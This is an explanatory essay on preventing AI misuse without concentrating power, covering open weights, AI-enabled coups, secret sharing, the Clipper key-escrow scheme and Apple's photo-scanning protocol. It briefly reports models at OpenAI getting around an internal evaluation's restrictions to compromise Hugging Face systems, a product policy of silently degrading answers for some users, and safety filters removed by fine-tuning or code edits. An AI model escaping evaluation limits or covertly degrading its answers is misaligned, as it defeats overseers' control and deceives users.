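# Designs for preventing AI misuse without concentrating power

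## The conflict between preventing misuse and spreading power

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. AI companies and governments try to prevent it by vetting users, monitoring what they do and limiting who may build the most capable systems. All of these measures give some people authority over how others use the technology. Power is concentrated when a small group gains control over others, or over a key technology, that nobody outside the group can check or reverse. Strong measures against misuse can concentrate power in this way, but weakening them leaves dangerous tools available to anyone.

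Researchers, companies and legislators have tried to prevent misuse without concentrating power. Some of their designs split a key among several holders so that nobody can act alone. Others screen data without revealing it to the screener, let customers keep the records of their own AI use, build jointly agreed rules into chips, or have a court or an outside evaluator oversee whoever holds the controls. A few of these designs are in use. Companies and governments withdrew others, and several are only proposals.

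Whittlestone and Ovadya were already weighing malicious use against concentration of power in 2019. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, quotes them and still describes the main disagreement as how much central control is justified, with technical answers missing.

### How protection creates power

Anyone who wants to restrict a capability has to show that the restriction does more good than harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces or escapes the consequences. Defenders can intervene at any stage. Against pornographic deepfakes, a company can stop its image generator from producing sexual images, a social network can keep the images from spreading, and a court can punish whoever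 made them. Anderljung and Hazell's shorter piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, favors intervening late in the chain where that works, because restricting the capability itself also blocks honest uses. For example, a language model that refuses to write anything about violence can't help with a violent scene in a novel. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think restricting a capability makes most sense when the harm would be severe, when later measures do little alone, and when the restriction can single out the people who would do harm. Biological weapons seem to clearly meet the first two conditions, since nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

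The tradeoff counts the honest uses that a restriction blocks. Somebody also has to do the restricting, and that is a separate cost.

Restricting a capability requires a gatekeeper who decides who may use it and on what terms. This is usually the developer, through structured access, in which people use the model over a service the developer controls and never hold the model itself. The developer can then filter requests, refuse them or close accounts, and it can use the same controls for purposes unrelated to misuse. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes a policy that the AI company Anthropic adopted in 2026, under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski is most bothered that Anthropic considered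 the decision its own to make. Public criticism worked as a check here, but only because the critics knew about the policy, which users would have had little way to detect from the worse answers alone.

Monitoring AI to prevent misuse gives someone the power to watch others. To catch a person who spreads an attack over dozens of harmless-looking requests, a company has to keep everyone's requests and read them together. Governments that want to restrain the development of dangerous models have to monitor hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), they must be able to locate, consolidate and monitor AI chips, and better algorithms push the monitoring towards smaller clusters. Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that any fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, rapidly becomes cheaper to reach, even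 if it was very expensive at first. A government that starts by monitoring a few giant data centres will therefore have to monitor more and more ordinary computing to contain the same capability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that hardware controls, once they exist, could also be used to surveil legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny access to computing for political reasons.

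Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that limits on who may develop AI create a privileged few. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard reasoned that such a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. Regulators who insist on a guarantee must therefore confine the public to a narrow service, while the people behind the service keep the full model, which they can retrain, study and use to build the next one faster. A licensing board would decide who may join them, making it, in Howard's words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He also doubted that anyone could enforce such limits without watching private computers, because people can link ordinary machines over the internet and train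 a model together. He wanted the law to regulate risky applications rather than development.

The gap Howard described between the full model and the public service now matters in practice. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, with what it presented as unprecedented capabilities for cyberattacks, the main question became who would get access. Howard's argument against regulating development has held up less well. It assumes that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts how, in July 2026, models at OpenAI got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had misused the models in the ordinary sense, and a law that covered only applications would hardly have applied to a developer's internal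 test.

Another reason to worry about who writes the rules is that a company can sincerely support a safety rule that also profits it by keeping a rival out. Outsiders have trouble telling how much each motive shaped the rule. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' safety views are sincere, but pointed out that the same companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

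### The danger of wide release

The obvious way to avoid a gatekeeper is to give the technology to everyone. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and its developer cannot restrict how they use it. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report, notes that others can get round these safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter without any fine-tuning, by deleting a few lines of code. A developer also cannot take back a release if serious harm follows.

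How long restricting access to AI models can delay misuse depends on how closely open models follow closed ones. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, published in September 2026, that open-weight models trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. If dangerous capabilities follow the same trend, restricting access to the leading closed models delays misuse by months. They may not, because the developer of an open model can withhold it or try to remove particular abilities before release. But Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, reports that the industry expects open-weight models with dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes a debate in the United States over whether developers should be allowed to release the weights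 of their most advanced models.

Howard answered that wide access also helps defenders, who far outnumber attackers. This argument is most persuasive in software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a related argument that Washington and the industry devote heavy resources to keeping bad actors out but underfund work to secure computer systems. Neither argument applies easily to biology, where nobody can protect a whole population overnight. Much of the disagreement about openness depends on whether people have software or biology in mind.

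### How much concentration is acceptable

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, considers the worst case, in which advanced AI makes cheap weapons against which no defence is practical. Defenders must prepare for every threat, while an attacker needs only one gap and can, for instance, release two pandemics at once. As capable models become cheaper to build, more people could acquire such a weapon. The only reliable remedy is then to stop them from acquiring it, which takes a central authority strong enough to overrule everyone else. The essay imagines the American and Chinese governments in that role and concludes that the outcome is "probably ok". It argues that AI would produce great abundance, so a few rulers with even a slight preference for other people's welfare could let everyone live well, and could use their own weapons to deter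 colleagues who disagreed.

A commenter disputed the last step, arguing that people with power have an urge to dominate as well as to help, and that in many of them the urge to dominate is stronger. On this view, ordinary people won political rights because they could threaten the powerful, as a peasant with a firearm could threaten a knight, and people who lose that ability will not keep their comforts for long. The essay's author later conceded having given too little weight to rulers who actively want bad outcomes. Some enforcement power may still be needed if the weapons are as bad as the essay supposes. But the claim that its holders would be benign has little support, and without that claim the case for enforcement becomes a case for finding some way to constrain the enforcer.

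People use the word "misuse" for two different threats. One is a weak actor, such as a terrorist cell, gaining a new ability to do harm. The other is an already powerful developer or government gaining a lasting advantage over everybody else. Filters, refusals and account bans work against the terrorist cell. They do much less against an executive who has the authority to switch them off, and better computer security does not help when the person misusing the model is entitled to use it. Refusals still help somewhat against such an executive, because if the ordinary model turns down requests to help seize power, the executive needs a version without safeguards, and a company can require several people to approve access to that version.

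*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could seize a state, and focuses mostly on powerful actors. Dictators still need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Forethought describes several ways AI could remove that need. The one most relevant to misuse prevention is exclusive access, in which a few people hold capabilities in weapons design, hacking or political strategy that nobody else can match. This can develop between companies, as rising costs reduce the number of competitors or a government merges the leading projects. It can also develop within a company that, as its models grow more dangerous, withholds them from the public and then from most of its own staff for sensible safety reasons. The chief executive may then ask for an exemption in the name of productivity, or a head of state may ask for one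 in the name of national security. Employees find it hard to refuse these requests, so the people best placed to abuse the capability become the only ones exempt from the restriction.

Forethought's account assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in these fields, so no past coup is a good test of it. The step about exemptions doesn't depend on that assumption, because people who impose a restriction can often exempt themselves from it, in AI as elsewhere.

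Forethought recommends that how widely a capability is shared should depend on what it is. Help with strategy should typically go to the public. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use them. Military capabilities should stay closed, but more than one government body should oversee them. Forethought's firmest advice is never to leave a dangerous capability with a single actor. Locking it away from everyone can also lead to this, since one person who bypasses the guardrails becomes that single actor. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks require it, though it accepts that such a project could reduce racing between companies and better protect models from theft.

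*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, rejects the choice between preventing misuse and spreading power. It describes one camp that wants tight control because bad actors could use frontier models, and another that sees the safety argument as a way for the big laboratories to consolidate power. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both worries legitimate but think neither camp's remedy addresses the other's worry. In their view, open models that lag behind the frontier avoid the safety problem but leave power concentrated, while open models at the frontier would have no enforceable safeguards. They also find current outside evaluation inadequate, because the laboratories still decide who gets access, when, to what, and how much of the result becomes public. They want new non-profit institutions with the money and computing power to work at the frontier, operating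 somewhere between secrecy and unrestricted release. Their precedent for this compromise is the patent, which gives an inventor temporary protection in return for disclosing the technique. Konwinski's proposal for a well-funded research commons is similar.

Asawa and Gonzalez say they cannot prescribe the exact design, which is the difficult part. An institution with deep access to frontier models would itself hold power over the models and the companies it studied. Calling the choice between preventing misuse and spreading power false is a bet that someone can build an arrangement in which people check one another without any of them dominating the others.

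### Structured transparency

One body of work treats this conflict as a problem about information. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) starts from cases in which people need to learn something from sensitive data but fear what else will happen to it. Structured transparency means arranging an information flow so that agreed parties learn agreed facts and nothing more. For example, a secret ballot reveals the total but not how each person voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

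Trask and colleagues divide the task into five components and illustrate them with a letter.

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it. The envelope lets the postal service carry the letter unread.
- Output privacy prevents the recipient from working back from the result to things the sender meant to keep private. The writer leaves sensitive details out of the letter.
- Input verification shows that the information comes from a source the recipient trusts, as a signature does.
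- Output verification shows that the processing went as agreed. A wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. The sender ships the letter in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

Older institutions struggle to provide all five at once, and Trask and colleagues attribute this to three problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually reuse it as they please, with only law or reputation to stop them. This problem is acute for open-weight models, since a download is a permanent copy. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. A customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals everything else on the card, and if she cut out the date of birth and showed only that, nobody would believe it. The dog avoids this problem by revealing only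 one fact about the bag.

A natural response to both problems is to appoint a trusted overseer who sees everything and reports only what is necessary. This leads to the recursive oversight problem. An overseer with enough information to check others could also misuse that information, so somebody must oversee the overseer, and that person needs the information too. Misuse monitoring has this problem because a reviewer who can read every conversation to find the dangerous ones can also read those of journalists and political opponents.

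Trask and colleagues think newer techniques ease the problem considerably. Some forms of cryptography let a computer work on data it cannot read, and zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together, these tools could let an auditor run an agreed test, such as a check for signs of fraud, and learn only the result. The auditor would then hold much less information worth abusing. They accept that the copy problem never goes away entirely, and that the tools can be used for bad ends as readily as good ones. A company could analyse its users' behaviour under perfect encryption and still use the findings to manipulate them. They ask of any supposedly ideal flow, "ideal for whom?", and cryptography cannot settle that question, because somebody still has to choose which test the auditor runs.

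### Secret sharing

Splitting control among several people is one way to keep any one person from making that choice alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative is an arithmetic form of secret sharing, which splits a secret into parts so that a set number of parts recovers it and fewer reveal nothing.

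A small case shows how it works. Three people are to share the secret number 7 so that any two can recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a second number at random, here 3, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means that numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The three holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.

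If the first two holders meet, they see the line rise by 3 in one step, so they go back one step from 10 and get 7. The first and third holders see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 7 the same way. The second and third holders find the same slope and go back two steps from 13 to get 7.

The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 0, with a slope of 10. It could also be 12, with a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random from seventeen values, so all the secrets remain equally likely. This works only because the numbers wrap around at 17. With ordinary positive whole numbers, the holder of a share of 10 would know that the secret was smaller than 10.

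To require k holders instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has k − 1 random coefficients, and replaces 17 with a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Any k points determine the curve, while k − 1 points leave every secret equally likely. This allows threshold control, in which an action needs the consent of at least k out of n keyholders. Any k keyholders can collude to abuse the secret, and any n − k + 1 can block its use by refusing, because only k − 1 others remain.

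| Keyholders (n) | Consents needed (k) | Colluders who can abuse the power | Refusers who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold makes abuse harder and paralysis easier by the same amount. The designer has to decide which is worse for the power in question.

The counting also depends on the keyholders being independent. Shamir shows how a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. If signing a cheque takes three shares, the president can sign alone. Similarly, if three keyholders all answer to the same employer or government, that employer or government has nearly as much control as if it held all three keys itself.

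A shared key is also vulnerable when it is used. In Shamir's cheque example, a machine takes three shares, rebuilds the signing key, signs, and destroys the key. Someone who tampered with the machine could keep a copy of the key and sign without the shareholders from then on. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other, so the whole secret doesn't have to exist in one place. Trask and colleagues use it as their main example of technical flow governance.

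### Secure enclaves and attestation

Some designs rely on hardware instead. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that is designed to keep its contents unreadable even to the machine's owner. Data arrive encrypted, the processor decrypts them only inside the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out. Attestation gives a remote user evidence of which program the enclave is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, signs it with a secret key tied to the chip, and sends it to the user. The user sends the data only if the fingerprint matches that of a program that they, or someone they trust, have already inspected. The scheme fails if the chip has a flaw or its maker signs false statements, so it shifts some of the user's trust from the machine's owner to the manufacturer. Attestation also only identifies the program, so if the inspected program does something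 objectionable, the enclave will still run it as written and keep its activity private.

### Four questions about power

All these tools move power around, and a design that protects people well in one respect can leave them exposed in another. Four questions bring out where the power ends up:

1. Who can see the data?
2. Who can grant or cut off use?
3. Who can change the rules?
4. Who outside can check all this?

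The bomb-sniffing dog does very well on the first question, since its handler learns only one fact about each bag. It has no bearing on the second, because the police still decide what happens to a passenger after an alert. It does poorly on the third, because an authority could retrain the dog to find banknotes and turn a bomb check into a search for cash without visibly changing the queue at the checkpoint. Passengers would find out only if someone independent of that authority could test the dog.

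## The Clipper chip and split-key wiretapping

In the 1990s the United States government tried to settle a dispute over wiretapping by splitting encryption keys. Encryption scrambles a conversation so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can understand it. Cheap telephone encryption would protect ordinary callers from eavesdroppers, but it would also protect criminals whose phones a court had allowed the police to tap. The government proposed key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key and releases it only under set conditions. Two separate keyholders would each hold half of the copy.

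The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 1993) presented the plan as a voluntary programme with industry. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed its main component, an encryption chip for telephones called Clipper. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reported in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that officials had also considered doing nothing, which might make wiretaps useless, and promoting weak encryption, which would leave everyone badly protected. They chose strong encryption with escrow and hoped it would shrink the market for encryption they could not undo.

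### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with a classified algorithm called Skipjack, which used 80-bit keys. The government's existing standard used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit, a 0 or a 1, doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper trying them one by one would have about 16.8 million (2²⁴) times as many to try.

The two phones agreed on a new session key for each call. The keyholders never received these session keys. They held the parts of a permanent device key, unique to each chip, which could unlock the session keys of all calls made with that chip.

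*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 paper by Denning and Smid, explains how the government made the two parts of a device key. Smid managed the programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert. The first part was a random string of 80 bits. The second had a 1 wherever the first part differed from the device key and a 0 wherever the two agreed. With four bits instead of 80, a device key of 1011 and a random first part of 0110 give a second part of 1101. Anyone with both parts can recover 1011 by comparing them in the same way. This is secret sharing with two holders, so one part alone reveals nothing about the key.

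Investigators also needed to know which chip they were listening to. Each chip therefore sent a law enforcement access field along with the call. The field contained the chip's serial number and the session key, which was encrypted with the device key. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that was the same in every chip and was also stored in investigators' equipment.

1. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap ran the scrambled call through a special computer. It removed the outer layer of encryption from the access field and displayed the serial number.
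2. They sent both keyholders a certification that they had authority for the wiretap, with the source of that authority, its end date and the chip's serial number.
3. Officers from each keyholder took its part from a safe with two locks and carried it to the monitoring site on a floppy disk.
4. The computer combined the parts into the device key, used that to unlock the session key of each call, and decrypted the conversation. Both phones used the same session key, so one device key opened both sides.
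5. When the authority ended, the investigators had to erase the device key and confirm to the keyholders that they had done so.

Splitting the keys protected them well while the parts were in the safes, but each whole key also existed elsewhere. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), required each keyholder to generate its part independently. But according to Denning and Smid, one workstation generated the complete device key and both parts, using random input from the two keyholders, with officers from both required to be in the room. In NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), officials acknowledged that the chip's original design did not include two-party control, which administrative rules would have to provide.

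The investigators' computer reassembled the whole key, which could decrypt far more than the calls a judge had approved. A device key lasted as long as its chip, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every later call and any earlier ones they had recorded. The government relied on investigators to erase the key as required, and planned a later version of the computer that would erase it automatically.

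### Two keyholders under one president

The Department of Justice (1994) announced the keyholders in February of that year, ten months after the White House had announced the plan. They were NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and a Treasury office called the Automated Systems Division. Jo Ann Harris, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, called them "two independent entities" in her testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Harris, 1994). She said the government had looked for experience with sensitive material, knowledge of computers and communications, the ability to respond at any hour, and a reputation for reliability, but she did not list independence from the people who would ask for the keys.

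Critics replied that both bodies answered to the president. The National Research Council considered this the most important drawback of using executive agencies. It warned that corruption at the top could spread downwards, and cited past attempts by the president's office to turn the tax service against political enemies. It also noted that the Treasury had law enforcement powers and could conduct some wiretaps, so a Treasury keyholder might face a conflict of interest. Harris answered that the Automated Systems Division did not belong to any of the Treasury's law enforcement agencies. That separated the keyholder from the Treasury's investigators, but not from the Treasury secretary or the president. NIST also had several roles, since it issued the standard, employed the programme's manager and held half of every key.

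The protection from splitting the keys depended on who was trying to abuse them. A thief or a bribed clerk at one agency would have got nothing useful, and stealing from both agencies in secret would have been much harder than stealing from one. A president who wanted to listen to opponents would have needed cooperation from staff in two departments, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist. But the president could give orders to both departments and dismiss their heads, so against abuse by a president the two agencies were closer to a single keyholder than to two independent ones.

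The release rules weakened the split further, because threshold control assumes that a keyholder can refuse. The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) stated that each keyholder "shall release" its part on receiving the certification. The procedures did not require the keyholders to see the court order. For federal criminal wiretaps, the investigating agency could write the certification itself, and a government lawyer had to confirm it as soon as practicable, possibly after the release. The keyholders could reject a faulty form, but the procedures did not let them judge whether a wiretap was justified.

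That judgement belonged to the court that authorised the wiretap, which was the strongest outside check in the scheme. Harris stressed that escrow gave the government no new power to intercept calls. But investigators needed no further approval from a judge to obtain the keys, so the scheme relied on them to use the keys only for calls the court had covered. The procedures required the Justice Department, whose own lawyers worked on these investigations, to check this in federal cases, but provided only that it "may" inquire in state cases.

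People whose calls the government decrypted had little recourse if officials broke the rules. The Attorney General had issued the rules without legislation, and they carried no specific penalties. Under these rules, a breach was not grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a trial. The people affected could read the rules but had no say in changing them.

The National Research Council examined other possible keyholders. Courts could use the keys to enforce the limits of their own orders, but they would also have to rule on any misconduct by their own staff. Private firms would be further from the president's control, but criminals might infiltrate such firms or even start one. A company that held its own keys would know when investigators had used them, which would be a problem if the suspects ran the company. The Council also described schemes in which any three of five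 keyholders could release a key. Mixing courts, firms and agencies among the five would have met the objection about the president much better than adding more agencies. The Council's best argument for government keyholders was that voters can replace a government that behaves badly, but voters can respond to misconduct only if they learn of it, and wiretaps are secret.

### Opposition and failure

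The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 1993), a civil liberties group, objected on the day of the announcement that the government seemed to have settled on its answer before hearing from the public. When NIST invited comments that summer, it had not yet said who would hold the keys or how they would release them. It received 320 responses, and nearly all of those from industry and individuals opposed the standard. The EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the responses, so the total overstates how many people objected unprompted. The responses from the 22 industry organisations are harder to discount. Nineteen complained that details of the escrow system were missing, and 15 objected to the secret algorithm.

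NIST answered that the identity of the keyholders was separate from the technical standard. That was correct for the encryption, but callers needed to know both to decide whether to trust the system. NIST also said that publishing the algorithm, Skipjack, would let people build devices that used it without escrow. The government had invited outside cryptographers to inspect the algorithm in secret, and they found no significant risk of a hidden way in, but everyone else had to rely on their report. In 1994, a researcher found a design flaw, which attracted wide publicity.

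Many respondents feared that a voluntary standard would lead to a ban on other encryption. The administration said it had no such plan. The National Research Council pointed out that no administration can bind the next one, and that widespread escrow would create the infrastructure a ban would need.

The voluntary approach also had a weakness for the government, because a careful criminal could buy a different device. Officials accepted this and hoped to catch careless criminals, who would use whatever was common and easy to get, so the plan needed Clipper to become common. The White House told the Attorney General to buy encryption devices with money from seized assets, and NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

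Clipper did not become common. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 secure telephone devices across four models, some of which had no Clipper chip. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were American government agencies. AT&T did not hide the chip, but its brochures did not draw attention to it, so customers had to know enough to ask about it.

The chip's prospects were worse abroad. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy a telephone openly designed to let the US government tap it, and it criticised the administration for having no coherent plan for international business. Eight industry organisations had told NIST that the standard would make American companies less competitive in foreign markets.

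The administration began to retreat within months of approving the standard. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that he wanted to work with industry on a different escrow system that could run in software, used no classified algorithm and allowed private keyholders. NIST withdrew the Clipper standard as obsolete in October 2015.

### The case against key escrow

Clipper's failure shows that customers did not want this version of key escrow. It provides little evidence about how often keyholders would have leaked or abused keys, because the system was used so little. When Denning and Smid wrote their article, they reported that the keyholders had not yet released any keys for a real wiretap.

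Whether escrow makes people safer also depends on the alternative. Most calls in the 1990s were unencrypted, and the National Research Council noted that a Clipper phone would have protected them from ordinary eavesdroppers. But a Clipper phone was less secure than the same phone without escrow, because escrow added a way to access the conversation that someone else controlled.

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued against building an extra route into encrypted communication in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). Their argument applied no matter who held the keys. Governments wanted fast, secret access to nearly all encrypted communication, and a system that provided this would have to store enormous numbers of keys, serve thousands of police agencies and detect false requests within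 hours. They thought nobody knew how to build such a system securely.

Most of the same people wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) after officials renewed their demands. By then many services used forward secrecy, discarding session keys after use so that a key stolen later could not expose earlier conversations. Guaranteed access for investigators works against this, because something that can unlock old messages has to be kept, as Clipper's device keys were. *Keys Under Doormats* also said that stores of access keys would attract the most capable attackers, and that a company operating worldwide would face demands from many governments, including repressive ones.

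Defenders of lawful access reply that these arguments are strongest against a universal system and that narrower systems could do better. Shamir, whose method of secret sharing underlies threshold control, proposed an early idea called partial key escrow, in which the keyholders would store only part of each key. In the Council's example they hold 216 of 256 bits, so investigators must still search 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possibilities for the other 40. Modern computers can do that quickly, but a designer could leave more bits out. The aim is to make recovering each key take so much computation that a government can investigate a few suspects but not listen to everyone.

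Other proposals apply only to phones the police have seized. In 2018 the computer scientist Stefan Savage described a phone that would release its access code only to someone who had kept it for a long time. This design can't support secret or mass surveillance, because the owner notices that the phone is gone. It also can't replace a wiretap, because it doesn't give police access to messages in transit.

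Better records would also help. The National Research Council thought officials would be deterred from tapping phones without authority if they had to approach keyholders, because each request left a trace. Denning and Smid accepted that logs reveal abuse only after it has happened. Logs are also a weak check if the only people who read them work for the government that made the requests.

These replies answer part of the cryptographers' case. Narrow access limits the damage when something goes wrong, and independent keyholders make abuse by one government harder. But the access mechanism still needs protection from theft for as long as it exists, and a government that gets narrow access can later ask for more.

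Governments have continued to seek access to encrypted data. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that its customers stored online. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest protection for such data from new British customers. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users. The European Commission scheduled a technology roadmap on police access to encrypted data for 2026. With the protection that Apple withdrew, only the customer's devices hold the keys, so Apple has no copy to divide between keyholders or to hand over. A government that wants access must get the company to change the product or to examine files on the customer's device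 before encryption, as Apple had planned to do with photos in 2021.

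## Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check customers' photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's staff would see nothing unless about 30 photos in one account matched, and then only low-resolution copies of those photos. Apple never launched the system, but it remains the most developed attempt by a large company at monitoring that reveals nothing until the number of matches reaches a threshold.

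In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple published, Bellare explained that customers expect their photos to stay private from Apple, and that the list of known abuse images must stay hidden from customers. Someone who could read the list could check which of their own images were on it. To keep both secret, Apple used private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest of either list.

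### How the matching worked

A program called NeuralHash turned each photo into a fingerprint, a short code meant to stay the same when someone resizes, crops or re-saves the image. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) stressed that NeuralHash could only recognise copies. Apple had not trained it to judge what a picture showed, so it was not meant to flag a parent's photo of a child in the bath, and it would miss a new abuse image. It ran only on photos bound for iCloud, so customers could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos.

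Child-safety organisations would supply the fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would disguise each fingerprint with a secret number and install the disguised list on every phone as part of the operating system. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a phone could compare photos with a list it could not read. In a simplified version that uses ordinary multiplication, if a listed image has the fingerprint 4 and Apple's secret number is 5, Apple puts 4 × 5 = 20 on the phone and keeps the 5 secret.

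For each photo, the phone picks a new random number, say 3. It multiplies the list entry by 3 and uses the result, 60, as the key to a small encrypted file called a safety voucher. It also multiplies the photo's fingerprint by 3 and sends the result to Apple with the voucher. If the photo is a copy of the listed image, its fingerprint is 4 and the phone sends 12. Apple's server multiplies 12 by the secret 5 and gets 60, which opens the voucher. If the photo's fingerprint is 7, the phone sends 21 and the server gets 105, which doesn't open it.

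The phone does the same work whether or not a photo matches, so nothing on it shows the result. With numbers this small, anyone who had the listed image could divide 20 by 4 and discover Apple's secret. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve instead, where nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. It also mixes in a second random number, so that Apple learns nothing about the photo's fingerprint from a failed match. The phone uses the fingerprint to choose which places in the list to look up, and Apple fills the empty places with random values so that the phone always finds something to compare.

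Apple still cannot see the picture after opening this lock, because the voucher's low-resolution copy of the photo is under a second lock. The key to that second lock is the same for the whole account and exists only on the customer's device. Each voucher carries one share of the key, made with Shamir's secret sharing. Once the server has more shares than the threshold, it can rebuild the key and open the low-resolution copies of all the matching photos. It still cannot open the vouchers of photos that did not match.

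Clipper's threshold was a number of keyholders, whereas Apple's was a number of matching photos. The phone had already sent the key shares, so the vouchers could be opened without anyone's agreement, and no one could block this by refusing.

Even below the threshold, the number of matches would be sensitive, because an account with twelve matches would look suspicious. Phones would therefore sometimes send dummy vouchers, which would look like matches to the server but contain no usable share. Apple claimed that below the threshold its servers "learn nothing about any of the user's photos", but the protocol that Bhowmick and colleagues describe gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The server could identify vouchers that were neither matches nor dummies, and so rule out most photos, but it could not tell which of the remaining vouchers were real matches. Other protocols hide this information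 too, but they did not meet Apple's limits on computing and communication.

After an account passed the threshold, Apple would test the low-resolution copies with a different fingerprinting method and then show them to human reviewers. The reviewers would disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation only if they confirmed that the pictures were abuse images. In the United States, the reports would go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police.

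### The false-alarm calculation

Apple needed the threshold because fingerprints sometimes match by accident. It assumed that one innocent photo in a million would do so. A customer with 100,000 innocent photos should then expect 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 false matches. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely, the chance of exactly k false matches is very close to

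0.905 × 0.1ᵏ ÷ k!

where 0.905 is the chance of no false match at all and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. Adding up the chances of k or more gives the probability of a false alarm at each possible threshold.

| Matches needed to flag an account | Chance of flagging a library of 100,000 innocent photos |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| 5 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | about 1 in 4 trillion |
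| 30 | about 3 in 10⁶³ |

A system that acted on a single match would wrongly flag about a tenth of such customers. Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion, and a threshold of eight matches would achieve that for a library of this size. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every customer had more photos than the largest library it stored. With a threshold of 30, the chance reaches one in a trillion only when a library has about six million photos.

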